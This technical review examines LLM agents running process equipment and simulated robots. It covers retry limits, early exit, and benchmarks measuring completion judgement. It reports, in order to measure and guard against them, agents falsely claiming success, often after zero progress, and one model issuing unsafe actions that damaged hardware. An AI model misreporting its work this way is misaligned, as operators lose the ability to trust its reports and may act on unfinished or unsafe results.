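In an early example from 2024, Vyas and Mercangöz had models switch a laboratory heater off above 27 °C and on below 25 °C for 40 minutes (*Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models*). A thermostat could do this job, and the check on each command used the same rule. GPT-3.5 gave the right command 60% of the time at first and 85% after retries. GPT-4o was right more than 99% of the time, so retries could help very little. GPT-4 was right 94% of the time at first but controlled the temperature worst, leaving it out of range for 22 of the 40 minutes. It was slow, and each command stayed in force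 while it worked on the next.

Nobody knows the right answer in advance on a real plant, so later versions test the action in a simulation first, as in *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (2025). Checking that a value lies within its permitted range is easier but can miss the problem. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a temperature target that is within range but unreachable because the cooling is already at its maximum. When the agent only chooses among a plant's operating modes, the check can be simpler, since a diagram of permitted transitions shows whether a route is allowed.

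#### Which errors a retry corrects

Retries help with occasional mistakes but much less with errors that the model makes consistently. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) asked models to find a route from a faulty state to a normal one through randomly generated diagrams, and allowed five retries. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found a valid route. A LLaMA model with 3 billion parameters found one on the first attempt in 25% of the largest diagrams, and five retries raised this only to 30%. Most of its retries repeated a route despite an instruction in the prompt to avoid it.

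Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, found a similar split on a simulated unit that mixes liquids from several tanks. GPT-4.1-mini completed all 60 runs without a retry, while GPT-4o-mini completed 51. Retries fixed every run that needed correcting, except when the fault was a worn pump or a faulty sensor, where they fixed 44% and 33%. With the worn pump, the model kept switching on the main pump as well as the correct equipment. It never left out anything needed in any scenario, so its errors consistently came from doing too much. These are small or old models, and current ones would surely make fewer such errors, but a model that has misunderstood a fault may well propose the same wrong remedy five times.

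#### What happens when the attempts run out

The studies differ most on this point. In the route-finding experiment, the software kept the last route even if it had failed the check, which is harmless on a diagram. Vyas and colleagues set a time limit instead of a number of attempts, and hand control to a safety system when that time runs out. *ThermoLLM* (2026), which controls the heating and cooling of a simulated building, allows no retries. If a plan is invalid or a request to the model fails, the system switches at once to fixed rules for that interval. The next decision is 15 minutes away and a building changes temperature slowly, so losing one decision probably has little effect.

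The OperAItor experiments compared several arrangements on the same plant. The agent could make up to four proposals per decision, each with at most three commands. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. These are the results for GPT-5 nano, a small model from 2025:

| Check on each proposal | If all four fail | Stops, deciding every 5 minutes | Stops, deciding on new alarms | Seconds per decision (new alarms) |
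|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond valid format and range | – | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Second call to the same model | No new command | 11 | 6 | 20 |
| 30-minute simulation | Best proposal, if better than doing nothing | 5 | 7 | 118 |
| Rules on evidence, authority and procedure | No new command | 5 | 5 | 28 |
| The same rules plus simulation | No new command | 6 | 7 | 99 |

Any of these agents did much better than no agent. The differences among the checks are harder to interpret, because Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once per scenario, and a gap of one or two stops could be chance. The rules did best with this model, but another model, Qwen3 8B, had eight stops with the rules and seven with no check. Asking the model to judge its own proposal looks like the weakest option. It led to more stops than no check in two of the five comparisons, and the most it prevented in any comparison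 was one.

In one scenario, a drum was leaking, and the unchecked agent lowered the setpoint for the drum's level, which drew out more liquid. The plant tripped 13 minutes after the leak began; with no agent, it would have tripped after 36 minutes. In the configuration with the simulation, the agent cut the feed instead, and the drum lasted until the leak ended.

That simulation was unrealistically accurate because it was an exact copy of the plant. The check also required a full recovery, so it accepted the first proposal in only 3% of decisions when the agent decided every five minutes. The arrangement worked because the software could fall back on the best partial remedy. If the fallback had been "no new command", the plant might have tripped.

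Doing nothing is a tolerable fallback on this plant because eight ordinary controllers keep running underneath the agent. On the rig, doing nothing leaves the valve open, so the harness should run the stop sequence when the attempts run out.

#### How many attempts there is time for

Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant during every decision, so slow checks had no effect on it. A real plant would have kept running. After one of the pumps failed, the simulated plant tripped in 6.9 minutes (414 seconds) if nobody acted. Mistral 7B, running on a local graphics card with the simulation as its check, took an average of 405 seconds per decision.

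The number of attempts should therefore come from the process. If harm follows $t_h$ seconds after the fault, detection takes $t_d$, the remedy takes $t_a$ to work and each attempt takes $t_p$, then the number of attempts is at most

$$n \le \frac{t_h - t_d - t_a}{t_p}.$$

In a separate test, the monitoring software needed up to 2 minutes to confirm the same kind of pump failure. That leaves about 290 seconds, minus the time the spare pump needs to restore the flow. Only two 100-second attempts would fit in that time, so a fixed limit of four would be too high. A time limit, which Vyas and colleagues use, allows fewer attempts when the model is slow.

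Retries can't fix some faults. In four of the 20 scenarios, the condenser had lost its cooling, and Vyas and Mercangöz found that none of the single actions they evaluated would keep the plant within its limits. A combination of actions might have worked, but an agent limited to one action at a time could keep retrying without success. The useful response is to call an operator or shut the plant down in an orderly way.

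### Stopping when progress stops

A stuck agent can keep running until it reaches its limit, so early exit tries to end the run sooner. *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of doing this. The intrinsic method adds an instruction to the agent's prompt to exit when the task is complete or, in a stricter wording, when further progress is unlikely. The extrinsic method calls the same model separately after every step, gives it the history of the run, and asks whether to stop. Its stricter wording lists repeated actions and an unachievable task among the reasons to stop.

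They measured the benefit and the damage separately. Redundancy steps are the steps taken after the last new subgoal:

$$RS = n_{\text{total}} - n_{\text{subgoal}}.$$

An agent that completes three subgoals out of four and then wanders for five steps has five redundant steps. A fully successful run has none, and in a run that completes no subgoal every step is redundant. Progress degradation is the progress lost by stopping, measured against a run without early exit:

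$$PD = \max(PR_{\text{ref}} - PR_{\text{exit}},\, 0),$$

where $PR$ is the share of subgoals completed. If early exit stops an agent at 75% of a task that it would otherwise have finished, the degradation is 25 percentage points.

All the tests took place in text simulations with a cap of 40 steps. In ALFWorld, a set of 134 household tasks, two of the four models gave these results:

| Method | Llama 3.1 70B: success | Average steps | Mistral 24B: success | Average steps |
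|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early exit | 76.1% | 19.0 | 58.2% | 25.9 |
| Exit instruction (intrinsic) | 61.2% | 13.8 | 31.3% | 17.4 |
| Separate check (extrinsic) | 70.2% | 13.4 | 57.5% | 20.5 |
| Check, then agent confirms | 80.6% | 17.0 | 57.5% | 25.7 |

Lu and colleagues describe the loss of performance as minor, which is fair for the best method with each model. With the separate check, Mistral completed one fewer of the 134 household tasks and took a fifth fewer steps. The exit instruction, however, cut the same model's successes by nearly half. The separate check's good result also did not carry over to simulated science experiments, where it cut Mistral's success from 15.6% to 3.3% because it ended runs after an average of 9.5 steps, down from 37. Llama scored higher when the agent also had to confirm, but the gain was six tasks and may be luck.

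Over 100 household tasks, the separate check saved Llama 560 steps but lost about six successes, or roughly 95 steps saved per lost success. The exit instruction saved Mistral only about 32 steps per lost success. Early exit saves no steps overall if restarting an abandoned task would take more steps than were saved per lost success.

The steps saved by stopping early can be more valuable when another model or a person takes over. Lu and colleagues let Mistral exit early and gave the rest of its 40 steps to the larger Llama model, which raised success by over 10% compared with Mistral alone. The pair solved seven tasks that Mistral alone had failed, but failed two that Mistral would have solved if it had continued. The larger model alone solved 76% of the tasks, so the arrangement makes most sense when that model is too expensive to use throughout or when the helper is a person.

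These methods need care on equipment, because waiting looks like being stuck. An agent heating the rig's water step by step reads the same thermometer 73 times and completes no new subgoal. A checker set up to detect repeated actions could well end the run by mistake. If a limit stopped the run at step 90, one step before the end, the redundancy measure would wrongly count all 72 steps since the tank was full as redundant.

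*SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 55 studies of how agents fail and lists circular reasoning and stopping too early as separate problems. One of its remedies for circular reasoning is to detect cycles in the agent's actions. On equipment, the detector should check the readings as well as the commands, because repeating a command is normal while the readings change as expected and suspicious when they don't.

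This is easy on the rig because its normal rates are known. With the heater on, 60 litres of water should warm by about 4.3 °C in three minutes. The harness could stop the run if the rise is less than 2 °C, which allows for heat loss and a noisy thermometer. With the valve open, the level should rise by 3.3 litres per step, so three identical readings in a row mean the sensor or the valve has failed. By then about 7 litres may have entered the tank. Neither rule needs a language model, and both would catch a fault long before a limit of 130 steps.

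### When another try is worth making

Suppose that an agent is trying to pick up a vial. Half of all such tasks are impossible, perhaps because the vial is stuck, and when the task is possible each try has a 30% chance of working. The first try then has a 15% chance. A failure makes it more likely that the task is one of the impossible ones. If $q$ is the share of tasks that are possible and $p$ the chance per try, then after $k$ failures

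$$P(\text{possible} \mid k \text{ failures}) = \frac{q(1-p)^k}{q(1-p)^k + (1-q)}.$$

For five failures, $0.7^5 = 0.168$, which gives

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.168}{0.5 \times 0.168 + 0.5} \approx 0.14,$$

and the sixth try has a chance of $0.3 \times 0.14$, or about 4%.

| Failures so far | Chance the task is possible | Chance the next try works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15% |
| 1 | 41% | 12% |
| 2 | 33% | 10% |
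| 3 | 26% | 8% |
| 4 | 19% | 6% |
| 5 | 14% | 4% |

Another try is worth making if its chance of success is greater than the expected loss from trying divided by the value of success. If that loss is a twentieth of the value of success, the chance must be above 5%. If the fifth try has a 6% chance of success and the sixth has 5% or less, the limit should be five tries. If each try could break a vial, the expected loss is much higher and the limit may be one.

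The answer depends heavily on what share of tasks are impossible. If the share were one in five, as with the condenser faults on the simulated plant, then after five failures there would still be a 40% chance that the task was possible and a 12% chance that the next try would succeed. An engineer can estimate the share by having a person attempt a sample of the tasks the agent failed.

The formula also assumes that each try is independent of the others. This was not true of the small LLaMA model that kept proposing the same route, and for an agent like that the true chance after five failures is lower than 4%. The chance could be higher if the harness sends back useful information after each failure, or if a different model takes the next try. A failed physical try may also push the vial out of reach or knock it over, so the harness should take new readings before each attempt and stop if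 the starting conditions no longer hold.

Retries in different layers multiply. If the tool server sends a failing command three times, the harness lets the model propose the same action four times, and a script restarts the run once, a single action can get $3 \times 4 \times 2 = 24$ attempts. To enforce a limit of five attempts per action, the controller has to count every attempt and keep the count when the run restarts.

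## How often agents misjudge whether the task is done

A limit on retries assumes that something can tell a successful try from a failed one. By default the agent judges this itself, and it can be wrong in either direction. On the rig, where the goal is 60 litres of water at 55 °C, there are four basic outcomes:

| Outcome | On the rig | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reached and reported | Water at 55 °C, agent reports success | The job is done |
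| Missed stop | Water at 55 °C, agent carries on | Wasted steps or overheated water |
| False completion claim | Water at 40 °C, agent reports success | Someone uses water that is too cold |
| Failure admitted | Heater broken, agent reports failure | Someone repairs the heater |

Some runs also reach a limit before the agent makes any claim. An ordinary success rate doesn't distinguish admitted failures from false completion claims, although of the two, only an admitted failure gives someone a reason to check the rig. Several benchmarks from 2026, all in simulation, distinguish these outcomes.

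### Household tasks seen through a camera

The most detailed measurements come from VIGIL, a set of 1,000 simulated household tasks that Chen, Fang and colleagues published in May 2026 in *Done, But Not Sure*. There are eight kinds of task, with 125 of each. Four kinds need one main skill: clicking on a named object, walking up to it, finding it, or reporting whether it is open or closed, on or off. The other four combine these skills, for example by having the agent take something out of a closed container. Step limits range from 5 to 40.

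At each step the agent sees one image from its own viewpoint. It receives no map and no message about whether its last action worked, and its only memory is a text record of up to 20 turns, without the earlier images. To finish, it must report a status, such as "success", "fail" or "open", and a short reason. A program then compares the status with the simulator's hidden state.

Each run gets two scores. World completion, W, is 1 if the goal holds when the run ends. Benchmark success, B, also requires a correct report:

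$$B = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad W = 1,\ \text{the run ended with a report, and the report matches the hidden state.}$$

Otherwise B is 0. The average of W over all runs is the share in which the agent got the world into the right state, and the average of W − B is the share in which it did so but failed to report it correctly.

Chen and colleagues compared 20 models and studied ten of them in detail. The table shows how the 1,000 runs ended for five of those ten. Some counts come from subtracting one published rate from another, and two of InternVL's counts are approximate because they draw on repeat runs.

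| Outcome | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Doubao-Seed-1.8 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | InternVL3.5-38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reached, correct report | 564 | 371 | 247 | 211 | 174 |
| Goal reached, no report | 4 | 17 | 4 | 15 | 201 |
| Wrong report | 246 | 372 | 540 | 699 | about 100 |
| Failure admitted | 6 | 8 | 108 | 13 | about 9 |
| Goal not reached, no report | 180 | 232 | 101 | 62 | 516 |

Four of these five models almost never reported failure. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to reach the goal in 748 runs and reported the failure in 13 of them. All five models are now old, and later models do better on other benchmarks.

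Most wrong reports were false completion claims, including 650 of Claude Sonnet 4's 699. The rest gave another incorrect status, such as "open" for a closed microwave. A few of these errors are arguably about format. RoboBrain2.5-4B, a small model tuned for robotics, scored zero on B in every task about an object's state because it answered only "success" or "fail".

The gap between W and B can mislead on its own. Claude Sonnet 4's gap is only 4 points, close to Doubao's 3, but it made nearly twice as many wrong reports. Its gap is small partly because it reached few goals that it could then misreport. B also gives an admitted failure and a false claim the same score of zero, so it is a poor guide for choosing an agent to run equipment.

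#### Reaching the goal and carrying on

Doubao and InternVL reached the goal almost equally often, in 404 runs (W = 40.4%) and 399 runs (W = 39.9%) respectively. Of Doubao's successes, 33 did not count toward B, 17 because it never reported and 16 because its report was wrong. For InternVL, 225 did not count, 201 of them because it never reported. B was therefore 37.1% for Doubao and 17.4% for InternVL. This 19.7-point difference comes almost entirely from runs in which InternVL reached the goal but did not stop to report it.

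After reaching the goal, InternVL mostly kept navigating. It did the same when it only had to click on a visible object and report it within five steps, so long tasks were not the cause. In those runs, it clicked on the right object 79% of the time but reported it correctly 16% of the time.

A higher step limit would probably not have helped much, because agents that sent a correct report usually did so almost as soon as they reached the goal. The average delay in those runs ranged from 0.9 to 1.9 steps across the ten models.

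Another apparent remedy, assuming success when the limit is reached, would have lowered B for eight of the ten models. Chen and colleagues found this by recalculating the scores as if every run had ended with a report of success. InternVL's B rose from 17.4% to 29.1%, but the report would have been wrong in the other 71% of its runs.

One error can fall while the other rises, as happened with two versions of Qwen3-VL-32B. The standard version failed to report success in 42% of the runs in which it reached the goal. The version that reasons at length before acting failed to in only 7%, but it made 260 false claims of success, compared with the standard version's 153. B improved from 18.9% to 26.4%, so an engineer who looked only at B would miss the increase in false claims.

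#### Claiming success after no progress

Chen and colleagues measured how far the task had advanced at each false claim of success. Their progress measure runs from 0 to 1 and combines conditions such as distance to the target, the state of the object and whether the agent clicked on the right thing. Depending on the model, 65% to 88% of false claims had a progress score of exactly zero, meaning the agent was no closer to the object and had changed nothing relevant to the task. False claims with scores above 0.75, where the agent had nearly finished, were rare or absent.

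Agents that stopped just short of the goal therefore account for few of these claims. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations, which the measure can't separate: the model misjudged the state of the task, or it used the report as a default way to end the run, whatever the state. An agent can also try to do the task and still make zero progress. If the task is to click on an egg and the agent clicks on something else, progress stays at zero, though the agent may well believe that it succeeded.

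The instructions already told the agent that seeing an object, being near it or attempting an action was not enough to report success. When Chen and colleagues removed these warnings for 20 open-weight configurations, B changed by at most 4.8 points and the pattern of errors stayed much the same. They did not repeat this test with the closed models, which include Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.4. Still, adding a line to the prompt that says "check before you report success" will probably not help much.

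#### Telling the agent when an action fails

In another experiment, the agent received two extra signals after each action: whether the object was out of reach and whether something had blocked its path. Real robots usually supply such information. Neither signal showed whether the task was complete. The table gives the changes in percentage points for six of the ten models.

| Model | W | B | Wrong reports | No report by the limit |
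|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 | −9.2 | −4.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | +12.1 | +12.6 | −4.6 | −8.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +8.0 | +12.1 | +4.0 | −17.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.5 | +2.3 | −3.6 | +3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −23.0 | +8.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.6 | +1.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |

Gemini and Doubao reached more goals and reported nearly all of the extra ones. Their main difficulty had been reaching the goal. InternVL met fewer blocked paths with the signals, 7 per run instead of 12, but still missed stops as often as before.

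Chen and colleagues count Claude Sonnet 4 among the models that the signals did not fix, since its B barely changed. On physical equipment, though, cutting wrong reports from 70% to 47% of runs would be a real gain. The agent also worked for longer, averaging 10.8 steps instead of 6.8. By subtraction, about 14 of the 23 percentage points must have become admitted failures or runs that the software ended for malformed actions. Either would be easier to deal with than a false claim. If a controller can detect that a valve did not move, passing that information to the agent is worthwhile.

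### Stronger models on simulated robot arms

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) tested newer models in nine configurations, each a model with its harness, on 25 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot. The tasks include stacking bowls, hanging a mug on a rack and opening a microwave. Each configuration attempted every task three times, for a total of 75 attempts per configuration and 675 overall.

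The agent sees camera images without depth and is not told where the objects are. It can read the position of its arms and whether a finger is touching something, but not what the finger is touching. It acts by calling robot functions directly or by writing short programs that call them. When it thinks the task is complete or that it can't go on, it calls a "done" function and states whether it succeeded. A hidden program checks the physical result, and the agent never sees the outcome of that check.

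GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, did best, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in two different harnesses. These are their claims in full:

| | GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5, reference harness | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Successful attempts** | **55** | **37** | **34** |
| Claimed success | 54 (98%) | 36 (97%) | 30 (88%) |
| Claimed failure | 1 (2%) | 0 | 1 (3%) |
| No claim | 0 | 1 (3%) | 3 (9%) |
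| **Failed attempts** | **20** | **38** | **41** |
| Claimed failure | 14 (70%) | 14 (37%) | 12 (29%) |
| Claimed success | 3 (15%) | 13 (34%) | 11 (27%) |
| No claim | 3 (15%) | 11 (29%) | 18 (44%) |
| **All attempts** | **75** | **75** | **75** |
| Ended by calling "done" | 72 (96%) | 63 (84%) | 54 (72%) |
| Ended with a correct claim | 68 (91%) | 50 (67%) | 42 (56%) |

All three configurations recognised nearly all of their successes. They differed mainly on failed attempts, where Astra usually reported failure and Opus 5 did so in about a third of cases.

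Opus 5 appears to make fewer false claims in Claude Code (27%) than in the reference harness (34%), but more of its attempts in Claude Code reached a limit on tool calls or simulated time before it claimed anything. A tight limit can lower the rate of false claims simply by stopping the agent before it makes one. Among failed attempts that did end with a claim, the claim was false 48% of the time in both Claude Code (11 of 23) and the reference harness (13 of 27). For Astra, the rate was 18% (3 of 17).

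These samples are small. Astra made false claims in 3 of 20 failed attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 38%. That range includes the rates for both Opus configurations. The attempts also repeat the same 25 scenes, so they provide less information than the same number of independent attempts would.

#### Attempts that ended without a claim

The other six configurations ended most attempts without making a claim. Claude Sonnet 5 made no claim in 70 of its 75 attempts, and 69 of those had reached a limit. Across all nine configurations, 345 of the 491 failed attempts (70%) ended this way. Nobody knows what the agents would have said with more time, so Lyu and colleagues are right to keep these attempts separate from wrong judgements.

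When the agents claimed success or failure, nearly all their errors were false claims of success. The nine configurations made 74 of these and only two false claims of failure. Of the 146 failed attempts that ended with a claim, about half (51%) ended with a claim of success.

Recorded missed stops are rare by comparison. Only 9 of the 184 successful attempts ended without a claim, but the scoring leaves some missed stops out. For 21 of the 25 tasks, the hidden program checks the scene only at the end of the attempt. If an agent stacks three blocks, carries on and knocks them over, it has missed its stop, but the attempt counts as an ordinary failure. Lyu and colleagues chose this rule so that agents would have to preserve the result. The software they built on had recorded success as soon as the condition held. For most tasks, VIGIL's W leaves out the same cases, because it too describes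 the state at the end of the run.

#### What a claim of success is worth

An operator usually sees what the agent claims but not the actual result, so the useful figure is the chance that a claim of success is true. That chance depends on the share $s$ of attempts that succeed, the share $c$ of successes that the agent claims, and the share $f$ of failures that it claims as successes.

$$P(\text{reached} \mid \text{success claimed}) = \frac{s\,c}{s\,c + (1-s)\,f}$$

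Astra succeeds in 73.3% of attempts ($s = 0.733$). It claims success in 98.2% of those ($c = 0.982$) and in 15% of its failed attempts ($f = 0.15$), so about 95% of its success claims are true. For Opus 5, the share is about 73% in either harness. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, it is at most 44%, because the model succeeded in 15 attempts and made 19 false claims.

An agent's claims of success become less reliable on harder tasks, even if its judgement stays the same. If Astra succeeded in only a quarter of attempts, with $c$ and $f$ unchanged, the chance that a claim of success was true would fall from 95% to 69%. Reliability measured on easy tasks is therefore a poor guide to reliability on difficult ones.

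### How failed runs ended in ICLWorld

*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested six models on harder tasks. The models controlled a simulated two-armed robot in 50 tabletop tasks, which are part of a larger benchmark that also covers computer use. Each task has an arbitrary rule, such as the order in which to load coloured blocks into a box, and the rule is either stated in text or shown in a video. The agent works through a control panel with three camera views. The panel shows whether each motion finished or was blocked, and it has separate buttons for "Done" and "Give up".

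| Model | Tasks completed | Failed runs: gave up | Failed runs: declared done | Failed runs: step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 26% | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 6% | 73% | 26% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8% | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 50% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27% | 44% | 56% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1% | 41% | 56% | 3% |

Astra and Opus 5.5 completed almost the same share of tasks, but Opus 5.5 falsely declared completion in 56% of its failed runs and Astra in 24%. These rates are fairly close to those in CodeActionBench, which were 48% for Opus 5 and 18% for Astra once attempts that ended without a claim are excluded. The tasks and harnesses differ, so the match may be partly luck, but in both cases the Opus model made false claims more often than Astra.

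If the shares in the table apply to all the runs behind the completion rates, Astra was right about 59% of the time when it reported "Done", and Opus 5.5 about 40%. GLM-5.3-Flash was right about 2% of the time because it almost never completed the task. Qwen3.8-Max judged its failures about as well as Astra did but completed far fewer tasks, so a model that completes more tasks is not always better at judging when it has failed.

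Misunderstanding the task explains few of these failures. On a subset of the tasks, Liu and colleagues asked each of three models a multiple-choice question about the rule before the model started. Astra answered 98% of the robot questions correctly but completed only 20% of the runs. In one failed run, it had to load four blocks into a box in a given order. It chose the right block first, but the block didn't settle into its cell. After repeatedly trying to grasp it again, Astra failed in a way that is good for an engineer, by stopping and reporting that it could not correct the position.

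### False claims without a camera

Agents also make false claims of completion when no camera is involved. In *From Language to Action* (March 2026), Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues gave agents a simulated mobile robot and a text description of its surroundings taken directly from the simulator. The tools also reported whether each movement, grasp or placement had worked. The agent had to put a mug, a box and a cube into a cupboard, then swap the mug and the cube. Swapping is harder because the robot can hold only one object at a time, so it must first put one of them down somewhere else.

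| Model | Trials of the swap | Actually succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 306 | 75.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 320 | 66.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81 | 44.4% |

DeepSeek claimed success in every trial, including about 75 failed swaps. GPT-4.1 and Qwen also claimed success in some failed trials. Claude Sonnet 4 never failed, so its trials don't show whether it would have reported a failure, and VIGIL suggests that it might not have. These are old models, and Shaji and colleagues ran compressed versions of DeepSeek and Qwen, which may have performed worse than the full models. Every trial also used the same starting positions.

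Some agents refused to start the swap because they believed they had already done it. Shaji and colleagues repeated the request and counted the trial as a failure after ten refusals.

False claims also carried over into later runs. The agent kept a searchable memory of past tasks, each labelled with the agent's own judgement of the outcome. More memories reduced the number of tool calls, but their effect on success was inconsistent, and Qwen did slightly worse at swapping. Shaji and colleagues suspect that failures labelled as successes caused this. On the rig, an agent that wrongly recorded "heated to 55 °C in ten minutes" could use that figure to plan its next run. A harness that stores past runs should therefore label them with the measured result.

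### Why agents get it wrong

#### Poor perception

Some errors start when the agent misreads what it sees. In one VIGIL task, the agent only had to say whether a microwave in front of it was open or closed. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 correctly said it was closed, but Doubao said it was open. Liu and colleagues likewise attribute the false declarations in ICLWorld to misreading the final scene in the camera views.

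Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, tested nine models on a pair of physical robot arms. One task was to stack bowls with walls so thin that the gripper gave the same reading whether it held a bowl or had closed on nothing. The only reliable check was to try lifting. The stronger models consistently did this, but the weaker ones often misread the gripper and wasted actions grasping bowls they already held. They failed, on a small scale, to recognize when to stop. Better vision alone would not have prevented this, because the agent needed to know that the reading was ambiguous and act to resolve it.

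Perception can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek made its false claims in a setting where the text described the objects correctly.

#### The report as a default exit

An agent may also report success because runs normally end that way, with little regard for what happened. Claude Sonnet 4 fits this description in VIGIL. It reported success in 94% of the runs in which it had reached the goal and in 92% of those in which it had not, so its decision to stop had almost nothing to do with whether it had reached the goal. Gemini's figures were 99% and 57%. The many success reports from runs with zero progress are also consistent with this explanation.

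Reporting "fail" would also have ended the run, so if the models reported "success" just to end it, something else must have led them to choose "success" over "fail". Agents in ICLWorld gave up in 41% to 76% of failed runs, perhaps because "Give up" was a separate button or because the models were newer. Nobody has tested the same models with both kinds of exit. A separate way to give up is easy to build, so it seems worth including on equipment anyway.

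#### Losing track of the task

The refusals to begin the swap are the clearest sign of an agent losing track, since it confused the previous task with the next one. This mistake is easy to make in VIGIL because the agent keeps no earlier images and has to rely on its own notes after it turns away from an object. CodeActionBench's reference harness shows the model images from only the two most recent rounds of observation unless it asks for older ones.

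A short memory could explain missed stops in long runs, but it is a poor explanation for InternVL, which missed most of its stops in five-step tasks. On current evidence, strong models with cameras probably make many of their errors by misreading the scene. Claude Sonnet 4's behavior in VIGIL fits reporting completion out of habit, and the text-only failures look more like models losing track of the task. The same model may well make all three kinds of error.

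#### What the experiments cannot separate

All of these benchmarks compare a claim with the state of the world, so they don't show which of the three causes produced a false claim. An agent that reports a closed fridge as open may have misread the image, assumed that its last command worked, or reported out of habit. The agent's written reason doesn't establish the cause, since a model can produce a plausible reason for a claim it would have made anyway. Requiring a report may itself add errors. Chen and colleagues point out that it could bring out failures that would stay hidden if the agent merely stopped.

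A fairly simple experiment would help identify why an agent misjudges whether the task is done. Liu and colleagues asked their questions about the rule in a separate copy of the conversation so that the answers could not affect the run. At the end of a run, a researcher could similarly ask one copy what the final image shows and another what the task requires. If both answers were right but the agent's claim about completion was still wrong, the cause would probably be neither perception nor memory. A better camera or sensor would help with misread scenes, a separate exit with reports made by habit, and a fresh statement of the task with an agent that has lost track of it.

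### From simulation to real equipment

None of these error rates comes from physical equipment. Lyu and colleagues describe transfer to physical robots as untested, as do Chen and colleagues. Hardware tests are harder to complete. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) tried to run a standard set of tasks on real robots with GPT-6 Astra, but stopped after the model repeatedly issued unsafe actions, some of which damaged hardware. The remaining trials are too selective to establish the model's reliability. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), an overview of the field, recommends publishing the rate of false completion claims alongside the success rate, which would make later hardware tests easier to compare.

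The rates could be higher or lower in a process plant. Plants have calibrated sensors, and reading "55.0 °C" is easier than judging from a picture whether a block is seated in its box. But a thermometer next to a heater can be wrong, whereas a simulator's text is always correct. None of the tasks involved a tank, a valve or a chemical reaction, so an engineer has to measure the rate on their own equipment.

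Unlike running equipment, ICLWorld's simulation also pauses while the model thinks. The same is true of RobotWorld, a benchmark of 84 robot tasks in which Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) also found agents mistaking unfinished tasks for finished ones. As in the simulated heater trials, the pause hides the effect of delay. On running equipment, a claim that was true at the agent's last reading may be false by the time it arrives.

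## Checking completion without relying on the agent

An agent's claim that it has completed a task is much more trustworthy when something other than the agent can confirm it. On equipment with sensors, the harness can compare the claim with measurements, but only after an engineer has decided which measurements count as success. For example, "Fill the tank to 60 litres and heat the water to 55 °C" is clear enough for a person, but it doesn't specify how close to 55 °C the water must be, how long it must stay there, where to measure it, or whether the heater may still be on afterwards.

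### Writing a measurable end condition

For the rig, an end condition could look like this:

| What must hold | Sensor | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of water | Level sensor | 58 to 62 litres |
| Temperature | Thermometer | 54 to 56 °C |
| Heater off | Current sensor on the heater | No current |
| Valve closed | Switch that the valve presses when shut | Closed |

All four must hold in every reading for three minutes. No reading may be more than 5 seconds old, so that a frozen data feed can't pass. With level $L$, temperature $T$, heater current $I$ and valve position $v$, the job is complete at time $t$ if

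$$|L(u)-60|\le 2,\quad |T(u)-55|\le 1,\quad I(u)=0,\quad v(u)=\text{closed}\quad\text{for all } u\in[t-180\,\text{s},\,t].$$

Each tolerance in the check should be justified. The level tolerance has to allow for the 3.3 litres that each step adds. Even if the agent shuts the valve at the best possible step, it can miss 60 litres by up to 1.7 litres, so a tolerance of 1 litre would fail good runs. The temperature tolerance depends on what the water is for and how accurate the thermometer is. If the water has to be within 1.5 °C of the target and the thermometer is accurate to 0.5 °C, only a reading within 1 °C of the target guarantees that the water is in range.

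The three minutes can start only once the heater is off, because a thermometer beside a working heater can read too high. After the heater goes off, the heat spreads and that reading falls. A tank that loses 200 W to the room cools by only 0.15 °C in three minutes, so a fall of a degree means the water was not evenly hot. An unstirred tank may need longer to reach an even temperature, and someone can check this beforehand with a second thermometer.

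The heater and valve conditions are there because the water can be exactly right while the run leaves the equipment in an unsafe state.

Some goals, including those of four CodeActionBench robot tasks, are events, which a final reading can't confirm. If the rig's water had to stay at 55 °C for ten minutes to dissolve a powder, the harness would have to check the recorded temperatures, since a reading taken an hour later wouldn't show how long the water had stayed at 55 °C.

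### How a bad reading passes

Suppose the harness ended the run at the first reading of 55 °C or more. If one reading in 1,000 is spuriously high, and the agent takes 73 readings while the water heats, the chance that one of them ends the run early is

$$1 - 0.999^{73} \approx 7\%.$$

Requiring readings to stay in range for three minutes makes it all but impossible for glitches to make an unfinished task look complete, as long as the glitches are unrelated. A loose cable, however, can produce many in a row.

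A holding time won't catch a stuck thermometer, which will show 55 °C indefinitely, but the heater's record can. If the current sensor shows that the 6 kW heater ran for 8 minutes, the heater delivered $480 \times 6 = 2{,}880$ kJ, enough to warm 60 litres of water by 11.5 °C. Water that started at 20 °C can't be above 32 °C, so a reading of 55 °C must be wrong.

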